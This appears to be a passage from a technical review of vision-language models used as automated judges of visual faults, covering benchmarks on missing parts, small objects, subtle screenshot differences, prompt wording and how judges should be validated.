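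### What rules can check

As with charts, a program can find some map faults without looking at a picture. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (He, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks for the detailed road maps that self-driving cars use. These maps store each lane as a set of coordinates, with links to the lanes that follow it. A rule can therefore test whether every point has a height, a lane is wide enough, or a lane wrongly leads back into itself.

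The team put 30 faults into a map of Braunschweig, Germany, ten of each of these kinds. The rules flagged all 30 and nothing else, and they had flagged nothing on the original map.

This result is far better than any VLM's on charts or screens, but the task is much easier. The team knew which kinds of fault to expect and had a rule for each, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies its rules correctly. Rules for missing heights, self-linked lanes and malformed lane edges found no violations in 45 other maps, and a rule for sharp turns found none in 13. Those maps may still contain faults that no rule covers.

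Rules also can't show whether the data match the world. *PAVE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenStreetMap's lane information with 44 real approaches to road junctions and found that the lane layout was correct for only 13. A three-lane road recorded as having two lanes can satisfy every rule about widths and links, so finding the error requires a photograph of the road.

The table applies this distinction to common map faults. Apart from the road checks, it is based on the information each check would require, since nobody seems to have measured error rates for all of these faults.

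| Fault | What a rule can check | When a picture is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contour has the wrong height printed on it | Whether the number matches the line's height in the data | When the map exists only as an image |
| Data points have moved | Whether the drawn coordinates match the source | When the source data are missing |
| Legend and map use different colours | Whether the colour settings match | When transparent layers change the colours that readers see |
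| Labels overlap | Whether the space they occupy overlaps | When the program doesn't record label positions |
| Road has the wrong number of lanes | Whether the data contradict themselves | To compare the map with the real road |
| Hazard zones are hard to tell from the background | Whether the colours differ by a set amount | To judge whether the zones stand out on the finished map |
| Map is too crowded | Whether it has more labels or symbols than a set limit | To judge whether important places are easy to find |

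The hazard-map program already divides the work this way. Ordinary code makes sure the hazard zones and their categories stay the same, and the VLM judges whether the map is clear.

Code can also make the visual task easier. When Liu, Wu and colleagues gave two VLMs the aerial and street-level photographs of a junction in a single request, the models got 49% to 64% of the lane layouts exactly right. When a program first traced the lanes and then showed the models one approach to the junction at a time, they got 86% to 91% exactly right.

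## Which visual details do they miss, and do they fail to see or fail to say?

A judge that misses a fault may have failed to detect the detail, or detected it and still given the wrong answer. A sharper picture can help only in the first case. Researchers have tested three kinds of detail that models often miss: absent parts, small objects and slight differences between two pictures. Most of the models in these tests are large or commercial, so there is little evidence on small ones.

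### Absent parts

*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that an object lacks a part it can't work without, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. It used 452 edited images, each a real photograph with one such part removed, and paired each with its original. A model saw one image at a time and had to say whether the named part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

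Qwen3-VL-8B is the only small model in the table. The other nine are commercial models or open-weight ones that run as online services. The last two columns show the results for these nine when they also received a hint that the part was missing.

| Judge | Missing parts reported | Complete objects flagged | Missing parts reported, hint before the question | Missing parts reported, hint after the first answer |
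|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.4% | 2.9% | | |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 3.8% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 0.9% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 3.5% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 2.2% | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 0.2% | 52.4% | 62.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 5.8% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 1.5% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 3.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
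| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 2.9% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| People | 97.6% | 0.0% | | |

The human score is slightly inflated because the team used the same three people's answers to choose which images to edit again. The gap is still very large. Qwen3-VL-8B labeled the missing part "clearly visible" in 69% of the edited images, so its answers usually expressed no doubt.

The model's reports are useful because it rarely flags a complete object. If 5% of objects lacked a part, about a third of its reports would be right. A pass would add little information, because 3.7% of the objects it passed would still lack a part, compared with 5% of all objects.

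Naming the part in the question could suggest to the model that it is there. To check this, Luo and colleagues asked five of the online models to list every part they could see, without naming any in the question. The removed part still appeared in 20% to 49% of the lists. The five models also ranked in the same order as before, so the wording of the original question can't be the main cause of the errors.

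The hint in the table was a made-up report that an object detector had not found the part. It helped more when the model had already answered and the prompt asked it to reconsider. Even then, 44% to 85% of the initial errors remained, depending on the model. The hint was given only with edited images, where the part really was missing, so the experiment did not measure how often a false hint would make these models flag a complete object.

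Real detectors would have produced less reliable hints. OWLv2, the best of three detectors that can search for any named object, reported the part in 86% of the original images at its usual threshold, but also in 74% of the images where the part was missing.

These photographs show everyday objects, and small models may be better or worse at noticing missing parts of a chart. In Rückert and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B noticed missing legends far more often than missing tick marks. One possible reason is that many good charts have no legend, whereas nearly all have ticks, just as nearly all kettles have spouts. If so, a judge is most likely to overlook a missing part when that part is almost always present.

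### Small objects

Shi and colleagues, whose architectural drawing shows how shrinking can almost erase a symbol, explain missed small objects with two quantities. The first, S, is the width of the target in visual tokens:

S = m × s / t,

where m is the target's size in pixels in the original image, s is the factor by which software scales the image, and t is the width of a token in pixels. The 74-pixel symbol in their drawing has an S of about 74 × 0.17 / 32 = 0.4. The second quantity, L, has no such simple formula. It stands for the amount of work in one request, meaning how much the model must search and how many objects it must report.

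The team gave 12 models an example of a symbol and asked for the position of every copy in an image. None of the models is small. The open ones are Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-VL-235B.

Recall, here the share of copies found, rose gradually with S. The S at which a model found half of the copies ranged from below 0.3 to about 1.3 and was 0.54 for Qwen3-VL-235B. More work per request lowered recall even when the symbols stayed the same size. Qwen3-VL-235B found every copy when an image contained two but only 22% when it contained 96. The commercial GPT-5.6 found 77% of the symbols when each request contained one piece of a drawing and 47% when each contained eight, although half of the eight-piece requests contained four symbols or fewer.

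Shi and colleagues turn this into a rule for splitting images:

1. Calculate S for the whole image. If it is below 1.5, enlarge the image until S reaches 1.5. Otherwise keep the scale.
2. Cut the image at that scale into the largest pieces that fit the model's token limit. Let neighbouring pieces overlap by the width of one target, so that no cut leaves a target incomplete in every piece.
3. If the pieces are crowded, cut them further without changing the scale.

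They prove that such a split can't lower the expected recall if the model never does worse with more tokens per target or with less surrounding content. Splitting also takes more computation. Covering an image of W by H pixels takes at least W × H × S² / m² tokens, so doubling S quadruples the minimum. For the architectural drawing, the minimum at S = 1.5 is about 35,000 tokens. The rule's 20 overlapping pieces take about 49,000, compared with 2,500 for the whole drawing in one shrunken image.

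The rule significantly raised recall in five of ten comparisons. Qwen3-VL-235B's recall rose from 37% to 56% on architectural drawings and from 5% to 12% on large floor plans. The floor plan result is still very poor, which suggests that S = 1.5 is not always enough or that the pieces were still too cluttered.

More pixels sometimes made results worse. On 14 large drawings, GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 0.89 with the longer side at 1,600 pixels. In the provider's high-resolution mode, which gave each symbol more tokens, its F1 fell to 0.33. It often reported about the right number of symbols but put them in the wrong places. All four cases in which extra pixels clearly hurt results involved OpenAI models that received unusually large images. Small models could have similar limits, and comparing results on a few images before increasing the resolution would help detect them.

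Splitting an image can also lower recall if the method shrinks the targets. One common method resizes every image until the symbol is 44 pixels wide, then cuts the image into tiles. On a small drawing with large symbols, this reduced S from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall dropped from 100% to 75%. Recall fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and data where the method shrank the symbols.

For a Qwen3-VL judge, a 24-pixel icon on a 720-by-1,600 screenshot has an S of 0.75, so the rule would double the scale. A program that draws its own screens can redraw them at twice the resolution, which adds detail that stretching the existing picture would not. Stretching helped some models but not others. When the team doubled images with 8-pixel symbols, GPT-5.6's recall rose from 65% to 83%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's stayed roughly the same.

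The guarantee covers only targets that a model can recognise without seeing what surrounds them. If a row of round buttons includes one square button, a piece showing only the square one would appear to have no defect. A user who splits screens should therefore keep similar elements together, or run a second check on the whole screen.

### Slight differences

Zhang and colleagues, whose DiffSpot test showed that models sometimes report differences between identical web pages, also measured which real differences they miss.

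The test software changes one style setting of one element in a page's code, such as corner roundness, and redraws the page. It keeps the before and after screenshots only if the pixels changed inside that element and nowhere else. There are 13 kinds of change, each in three sizes, with 100 pairs of screenshots for every combination. A language model checks whether the judge's list of differences includes the real one.

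| Judge | Large changes named | Medium changes named | Small changes named | All changes named | Unchanged pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9 billion parameters) | 24.5% | 17.6% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct (larger) | 14.5% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| GLM-4.6V (larger) | 17.0% | 10.9% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking (larger) | 30.1% | 17.3% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 1.2% |
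| Kimi K2.5 (larger) | 54.2% | 36.4% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 48.8% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (commercial) | 41.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (commercial) | 60.5% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% |

GLM-4.6V-Flash, the only small model, names more changes than the much larger GLM-4.6V, but it also reports changes in far more unchanged pairs. It may simply report more differences of every kind. The results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

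Some of the small changes are hard for anyone to see. The smallest change in letter spacing, for example, is 0.06 of the font size, or about one pixel per letter in 16-pixel text. But the number of changed pixels doesn't explain which kinds of change are hard. Across the 13 kinds, its correlation with the average detection rate is only −0.08.

The kind of change matters much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 87% of the changes in how a row of items spreads across the page, and Claude Opus 4.7 named 70% of the changes in wording. No model named more than 27% of the changes in the direction of a colour gradient, even though these alter many pixels. The median model named 13% of the changes in corner roundness and only 4% of the changes in line spacing. Similarly, on phone screens, commercial judges found most broken words but missed many touching letters.

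A likely reason is that models handle details better when they have words for them. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models matched parts of objects, artificial shapes and faces much better when they could name what they were matching. When they couldn't, they tended to fall back on unreliable or invented descriptions. A changed word is already text, but a particular line spacing has no everyday name.

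DiffSpot can't show whether a model fails to see these changes or fails to describe them, because an answer counts only if it names the right change. This may not matter in practice, because when the same software draws both screenshots, a few lines of code can compare them pixel by pixel and find every such change. Zhang and colleagues checked their pairs this way. The VLM then only has to judge whether a change is a fault. Pixel comparison doesn't work if different programs drew the two pictures, since almost every pixel may differ slightly.

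### Is the answer already inside the model?

Earlier work also suggested that models pick up more visual detail than their answers show. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) found that four commercial models averaged 58% on simple puzzles, such as whether two circles overlap. But when it checked the vision encoders of two small open models on two of the puzzles, they held enough information to solve both almost perfectly.

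Luo and colleagues looked for a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-8B. As the model processes a prompt, each of its 36 layers produces a list of numbers, its internal state, for every token. The team took the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell edited images from originals using a weighted sum of these numbers, then tested it on photographs it hadn't seen in training.

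They measured the classifier's success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen edited image scores higher than a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.94 from the second layer to the last.

The model's own answers separated the images less well. When it had to answer without reasoning, the probability it assigned to "not visible" had an AUROC of 0.82. When it reasoned first, it answered correctly on only 29% of the edited images.

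These figures measure different things. The AUROC of 0.82 describes how well the probabilities rank the images, whatever the cutoff, not the percentage of answers that are right. On average, the model gave "not visible" a probability of 0.42 for edited images and 0.09 for originals. Despite this clear difference, "clearly visible" often still had the higher probability for edited images. In a subset of 179 pairs, the immediate answer was "not visible" for 37% of the edited images, not far above the 28% for the reasoned answer. Much of the apparent loss of information between the probabilities and the reasoned answers therefore comes from converting a probability into a single answer.

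The classifier may have scored highly only by detecting that images had been edited, without detecting what was missing. It learned to separate edited images from originals, and editing leaves its own traces. A generative image editor produced 64% of the edited images and often changed their resolution. Luo and colleagues point out that the classifier already reached 0.87 at the first layer, which seems early for recognising a missing part such as a kettle's spout. They also trained classifiers on small areas of the image, and those trained on an area far from the missing part did as well as those trained on the area where the part had been.

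The model's immediate answer is better evidence that it detects that a part is missing, because nobody trained it to detect editing and the question was about a particular part. Traces of editing could still affect the answer, but they give no obvious reason to call a handlebar invisible.

The team also tried to steer the model towards the right answer while it was reasoning. They calculated the average difference between its internal states for edited and original images at one layer, then added a multiple of that difference to the state. At the strongest setting, the detection rate rose from 28% to 65%, but the false alarm rate rose from 3% to 22%. The change may only have made the model more likely to answer "not visible" for both kinds of image, so the result doesn't show that it became better at telling edited images from originals.

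Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, avoided editing traces by using ordinary photographs. They asked two small models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of an object. At each layer, they converted the internal state of the visual tokens covering the object into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary, and checked whether the right word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives. One classifier combined the results from all layers to decide whether the model had encoded the right answer, and a second checked that the model had located the object.

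By this measure, the necessary information was present in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's. Because the classifiers make mistakes too, the team also calculated a cautious lower limit:

The measure is 1 minus a ratio. The ratio is the share of errors with no evidence found in the original image, divided by the share of the same errors with no evidence found after adding noise to the object.

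When noise weakens the evidence, the method correctly finds nothing in 77.5% of cases for LLaVA and 61% for Qwen. These figures are lower limits on how often it would find nothing when the evidence is absent, assuming it does so at least as often as when the evidence is noisy.

The team then made the model give more weight to the tokens that cover the object. This corrected 25% of the errors where they had found the evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their explanation, but three quarters of the errors that should have been easiest to correct remained. The method also requires the object's location, which a judge searching for an unknown fault does not have.

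*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that even when models answered wrongly, their deeper layers gave more weight to the parts of the image that contained the evidence than to other parts. This shows that the models were using the right region, but not that they had extracted the right detail from it. A model can also read all the details and still connect them wrongly, as Qwen3.5-9B did with the heights on contour maps.

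These studies make it likely that when small models wrongly answer simple questions about clearly visible objects, they often have the information they need. It is risky to assume the same about a slightly wrong corner radius or letter spacing. The method in *Encoded but Unused* looks for words such as "red" or "wood", so it suits the kind of detail that models express most easily. If software has shrunk a symbol to less than half a token, much of its detail is lost before the model receives the picture.

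A user can get a rough idea of why the judge missed a fault by cropping the faulty element with a few similar ones around it and showing the judge an enlarged copy. If the judge now reports the fault, the full picture probably gave it too little detail or too much to search. If it still misses the fault, more pixels are unlikely to help. The user should test clean elements the same way, in case the judge flags every enlarged crop.

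## How do the question and the surrounding text change the verdict?

Small models tend to accept faulty charts but report faults on clean phone screens. The requests also differed, since Wu and colleagues asked the models to accept or reject a chart, while Sun and colleagues asked them to draw a box around every fault on a screen.

The request is an obvious possible cause, but the tests also differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues showed the judge the original chart, whereas Sun and colleagues gave it nothing to compare the screen with. The table shows how often small models flagged clean images under several combinations.

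| Small model | Request | Original shown? | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Accept or reject a copied chart | Yes | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Accept or reject an edited chart | Yes | 19% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Box every fault on a real phone screen | No | 93% |
| InternVL3-8B | List up to three problems in a web chart | No | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accept or reject a copied chart | Yes | 5% |
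| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accept or reject an edited chart | Yes | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | List up to three problems in a web chart | No | 39% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | List the differences between two screenshots | Yes | 24% |

The kind of picture can't fully explain how often models wrongly flag good images, because InternVL3-8B flagged 90% of clean charts when Tonglet and colleagues asked it to list the charts' problems. The request can't fully explain it either, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 5% of good copies but 44% of good edits, although both tests asked it to accept or reject a chart with the original in view. Showing the original may matter as much as the request, since GLM-4.6V-Flash flagged only about a quarter of the unchanged pairs even when asked to list differences.

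No published study seems to have tried both requests on the same small model with the same images, so the idea that asking for faults causes false alarms is an inference, though there are good reasons to suspect it.

### Why a request for faults may invite reports

One reason is simple arithmetic. A judge that lists faults has to pass every element on a page before it can call the page clean. If it wrongly reports each element with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a clean page with n elements is

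1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a judge checks 40 elements separately and wrongly flags each one 5% of the time, it will flag 87% of clean pages, assuming the errors are independent. A judge that makes one overall decision has only one chance to be wrong. Real errors are not independent, but the effect could still be large on a crowded screen. Qwen3.5-9B draws about eight boxes per screen, so it would have to be far more selective before many clean screens passed.

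Models may also favour the answer that agrees with the question. *FuzzingRL* (2026), which uses a trained model to search for questions that VLMs get wrong, reports that VLMs answer "yes" too often on some yes-or-no questions. This tendency would make a judge lenient when asked whether a chart matches its original, and harsh when asked whether a screen has faults. Training examples could strengthen the tendency, because people who ask for a list of problems are usually asking about something that has them.

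The form of a question can also change how much a model uses the picture. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in its own words and asked them again in yes-or-no and multiple-choice form. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model. It got at least one of the new versions wrong in up to 26% of cases on one set of questions and up to 38% on another. This happened most often with questions about counting and the positions of objects.

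The same team measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered open questions, about 19% of its attention went to the part of the image that held the answer. For yes-or-no questions, the share fell to about 12%, and more attention went to parts of the image that carry little meaning. Fan and colleagues conclude that this shift is the main cause of the lost accuracy.

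Asking whether to accept or reject a picture is also a closed question, so it may lead a small model to use less of the picture and miss more faults. But the questions tested were about what a picture shows, and none asked for faults. An open question about one chair is also a much narrower task than asking for everything wrong with a screen.

### Scores, pairs and references

The evidence on other changes to the question is better, but it comes from large models. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) presented the same items to the same judges in several ways. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open Qwen3.5-397B.

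The FOCUS test set has over 4,000 altered items with 40 kinds of alteration. Some are written answers about a picture. Others, closer to the subject here, are pictures generated by a model from a text prompt and then edited. For example, a shadow might point towards the light, or a shop sign might read "COEFEE". People checked every alteration and set aside the harmless ones as hard negatives, which a judge should not penalise.

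The researchers compared three methods:

- **Single scoring:** the judge scores the original and the altered picture separately. An unchanged score counts as a miss.
- **Pairwise choice:** the judge sees both pictures, once in each order. Anything other than a clear choice of the original counts as a miss.
- **Scoring with a reference:** the judge scores the altered picture with the original beside it. A perfect score counts as a miss.

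They also tried prompts that list several aspects of quality and require a separate judgement on each. The table shows averages over the four judges for generated pictures, calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Faulty pictures missed | Harmless changes that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 52% | 38% |
| Single score, aspect by aspect | 39% | 51% |
| Pairwise choice | 33% | 72% |
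| Pairwise choice, aspect by aspect | 23% | 86% |
| Score with a reference | 27% | 66% |

Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise choice, aspect by aspect, because it misses the fewest faults. But with methods that miss fewer faults, the judges also react to more harmless changes. With the recommended method, they reacted to 77% of the faults and 86% of the harmless changes, so their preference for the original is almost no evidence that the other picture has a fault. Single scoring separates faults from harmless changes slightly better, at 48% and 38%, but still poorly.

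Some of these reactions to harmless changes may be fair. The editing model could have made the picture slightly uglier without contradicting the prompt, and a judge that has to compare two pictures may pick the prettier one. Even so, a low miss rate on pairs does not by itself show that a judge recognises faults.

Judging each aspect separately probably raises both figures for the same reason that listing faults does. The judge gets credit if its score changes on any relevant aspect, so each extra aspect gives the score another chance to change. A general grading rubric adds no such chances, and judges given one still missed about 52% of faulty pictures. On written answers, judges missed 32% to 44% of the errors when they scored one answer at a time with a plain prompt, compared with 12% to 16% when they chose between two answers on each aspect.

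The choice of reference also affects the verdict. In the main test, the reference differed from the altered picture only in the alteration. When Khan and colleagues used a different but equally correct picture as the reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate fell from 22% to 16%, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 28% to 17%. They see this as a benefit of varied references. The judges may instead be withholding a perfect score from any picture that looks unlike its reference, and the study gives no figure for harmless changes in this trial.

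The judges' explanations sometimes mentioned an error that had not affected the score, especially in single scoring. Counting these mentions as detections reduced the miss rate only slightly. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In single scoring of pictures, a medium reasoning setting worked better than the highest one.

### How much does the wording matter?

The wording of a prompt can matter much less than the model that receives it. *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,006 three-dimensional objects that software from the games company Roblox generated from short descriptions. A judge received the description and a grid of still views of the object, then marked each of nine named defects as present or absent. Five concern shape, such as a missing part, and four concern texture, the object's coloured surface.

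The researchers combined three camera arrangements, seven kinds of picture (such as colour images or depth maps) and four prompts. They ran all 84 combinations with eight judges, none of them small. To measure agreement with human labels, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. For shape defects, the gap between the best and worst judge was about 0.17. The gap was about 0.02 between the best and worst kind of picture, about 0.02 between camera arrangements and about 0.01 between prompts. Fourteen views worked no better than six.

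The shortest prompt defined each defect in one sentence. The longest was more than twice as long and added detailed criteria and examples. With six colour views, the longest prompt raised average MCC from 0.147 to 0.150 for shape and from 0.051 to 0.082 for texture. The best settings varied from judge to judge, so a change that helped one could hurt another, especially a change in the kind of picture.

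The request may still matter despite these results. All four prompts asked for the same nine yes-or-no answers, so we can't use them to compare a single verdict with an open search for faults. A new prompt could also make a judge more or less lenient without changing its MCC. If half the images are faulty, a judge that catches 30% of the faulty ones and flags 10% of the clean ones has an MCC of 0.25, and so does one that catches 90% and flags 70%.

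The only small model in the study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was later compared with 11 other judges using the same prompt and views. On cases where two experts agreed, its MCC was 0.02 for shape and 0.08 for texture, compared with 0.30 and 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against a larger set of labels from trained annotators, its F1 for texture defects was 0.04. A judge that flagged every defect on every object would have scored about 0.7, because texture defects are common in this collection. Qwen2.5-VL-7B must therefore have reported very few of them, so a checklist of named faults evidently does not lead every small model to report faults that aren't there.

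### Rare faults and common faults

The 12 judges report missing parts too often and texture defects too rarely. The table shows their average results against the trained annotators' labels. The last column is an estimate from the other three.

| Defect | Objects affected | Precision | Detection rate | Objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing part | 6% | 14% | 35% | 15% |
| Misplaced or overlapping texture | 55% | 56% | 19% | 19% |
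| Noisy, blurred or grainy texture | 82% | 89% | 31% | 29% |

Base rates explain much of the difference. The judges report missing parts and misplaced texture about equally often, but misplaced texture is nine times as common. A judge that flags 15% to 20% of objects for every type of defect will report rare defects too often and common defects too rarely. Results from Luo and colleagues' photographs fit this explanation, since half of the objects lacked a part and models reported too few missing parts.

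The type of defect may also contribute. A judge must decide which parts a short description implies before it can report one missing, and it may expect a part that the annotators did not require. Texture defects are often a matter of degree, and the annotators agreed on them less than on most shape defects. Zhao and colleagues did not test any of these causes separately.

A judge's overall flag rate on charts or screens can look about right while most of its individual reports are wrong. For example, it could report too many missing legends and too few cramped labels, and the two errors would partly cancel out in the total.

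### Verdict first, last or alone

Many prompts require a verdict and a description of the image in one answer. If the verdict comes first, the model might reject an image and then support that verdict by describing a fault that isn't there.

*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with computer-generated photographs of solar installation work. The judge had to say whether each photo was adequate proof of the work and answer a factual question about it. For example, a tape measure between the roof and a panel should stand upright, and the factual question was whether it leaned. The researchers gave 150 photos to nine models, none of them small, and changed the order of the two questions or left one out.

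The table counts the photos in which each model reported a defect, such as a leaning tape or a missing bolt, and the photos it rejected.

| Model | Defects, verdict first | Defects, verdict last | Defects, no verdict | Rejected, verdict first | Rejected, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82 | 85 | 83 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94 | 97 | 88 | 104 | 108 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 125 | 103 | 66 | 125 | 133 |
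| Gemma 4 31B (larger open model) | 92 | 96 | 78 | 101 | 107 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58 | 53 | 56 | 76 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 70 | 61 | 81 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 113 | 141 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 118 | 110 | 122 | 120 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (larger open model) | 82 | 74 | 76 | 91 | 105 |

For seven of the nine models, removing the request for a verdict changed the number of reported defects no more than repeating the original prompt did. The two cheapest models were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported 125 defects when it gave its verdict first and 66 when it gave none, and Gemma 4 31B's count fell from 92 to 78. These two models seem to report some defects only because the prompt also asks for a verdict.

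Three models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 Flash, rejected significantly more photos when the factual question was left out and they gave only a verdict. At least 75 of the 150 photos were acceptable according to the software that generated and scored them. Claude Opus 5 passed only nine photos when asked for a verdict alone, so it wrongly rejected at least 66 acceptable ones. With the factual question included, it wrongly rejected at least 38.

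In both versions, the model's written answer began with the verdict, so the factual answer that followed can't have influenced it. The extra question must have affected the verdict through the prompt itself or through any reasoning before the answer. These three models rejected the most when asked only to accept or reject, which is also evidence against the simplest explanation of the difference between charts and screens.

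Perrault and colleagues did include three small models in their main test, which covers more kinds of photo and asks for the verdict first.

| Small model | Inadequate photos caught | Good photos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 82% | 50% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 60% | 21% |

These judges had to accept or reject a photo without an original to compare it with. They raised false alarms more often than most small models did on copied charts, but much less often than Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B did on phone screens. This suggests the gap between charts and screens comes partly from the missing original and partly from the request for a list of faults, though the models and pictures also differ.

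Nobody re-asked the small models in these ways. The two cheapest models were the only ones that clearly reported fewer defects when the prompt asked for no verdict, so smaller models might do the same. But rearranging the questions will not correct a misread picture. On average, the 26 models in the main test called the upright tape tilted in 75% of the acceptable photos. Nearly all of their wrong rejections in that task came with misreadings of this kind.

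### A picture the judge should ignore

Irrelevant material can also change a verdict. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to label phrases in 200 sentences on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. In one sentence, someone "kicked the bucket" after a long illness, which is figurative whatever picture accompanies it. The researchers told the models to ignore the picture and use only the sentence.

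Adding a picture that matched the meaning of the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels on average, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. For comparison, keeping the picture but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%.

For the two small judges, pictures changed about 30% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's labels and about 41% of the older Qwen2-VL-7B's, compared with about 10% for the commercial GPT-5.2. The content of the picture hardly seemed to matter. When the two pictures led to different labels, the small models' labels moved towards the meaning the picture showed about half the time, as they would by chance.

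Adding a picture to the prompt barely changed accuracy. Across all the judges, agreement with the human majority was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. Individual labels did change, but about as many became right as became wrong. A user who adds an example screenshot or a company logo to a prompt might therefore see no change in overall accuracy, even though the judge now flags different screens.

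That is an extrapolation, since these judges labelled sentences. All the pictures also related to the phrase in some way, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a completely unrelated picture. Omar and colleagues turned off reasoning mode in the models that had one.

### Text that sounds more informative

Confident text can influence a model's verdict more than the picture does. Luo and colleagues added made-up detector reports to their prompts, which moved large models towards the right answer, but text can also move a model towards the wrong one.

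Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two written answers about a picture in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. One question was about the name of a park. The correct answer was that the picture doesn't show the name, while the other gave an invented name, supposedly written on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly answered that the name was not visible.

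The team calls this informativeness bias. To measure it, they had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the picture, which of two answers was more informative. They then compared each judge's accuracy when the better answer was the more informative one with its accuracy when it was not. As a judge, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when the better answer was more informative and 26% of the time when it was not, a gap of 59 points. Most of the other models also had gaps of more than 50 points.

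A preference for longer answers explains only part of this. With pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's gap fell from 59 to 45 points.

Two of the eight judges in the study were small. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B agreed with the human choice about 65% of the time on one test, with or without the picture. On the other test, the picture raised its accuracy by only two points. Phi-4-multimodal showed less informativeness bias than the other models but was less accurate, at 59% and 55% on the two tests.

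In the proposed remedy, the judge corrects both answers against the picture, merges the corrected versions and compares each original answer with the merged one. This raised LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy from 65% to 71% on the first test and Phi-4-multimodal's from 59% to 63%, but it roughly doubled the time per judgement for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. A simpler method, in which the judge writes its own answer and uses it as the reference, made GPT-4o reject correct details that its own answer had left out.

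These judges were grading text, so the results don't show that a chart judge ignores the chart. In the test on three-dimensional objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly used the pictures. Its MCC for shape defects was 0.10 with the text alone, 0.25 with the pictures alone and 0.30 with both.

The risk is probably greatest when a prompt includes a written claim about the image. A program that repairs charts might send its judge a note that it has moved the legend and removed all the overlaps. Zou and colleagues did not test such notes, but their results suggest that a detailed and confident one could lead the judge to approve a chart that still has the fault. The judge needs to know what the program was asked to do, but it doesn't need the program's account of how well it did.

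## How should a judge be tested before its verdicts are used?

A judge's error rates depend on the prompt and the kind of image, so anyone who plans to rely on a judge needs to measure those rates on their own images. This requires images with known answers, which take time to prepare, so many studies instead measure how often the judge agrees with a stronger model.

### Agreement is not an error rate

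Suppose 5% of the charts in a batch are faulty, and a small judge and a large one both pass every chart. They agree 100% of the time but catch none of the faulty charts.

*Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters agreed with about 100,000 reference judgments. The reference judgments came from GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, a large open model trained for judging. The small models graded written answers about charts, not the charts themselves. They either picked the better of two answers or scored one answer from 1 to 5.

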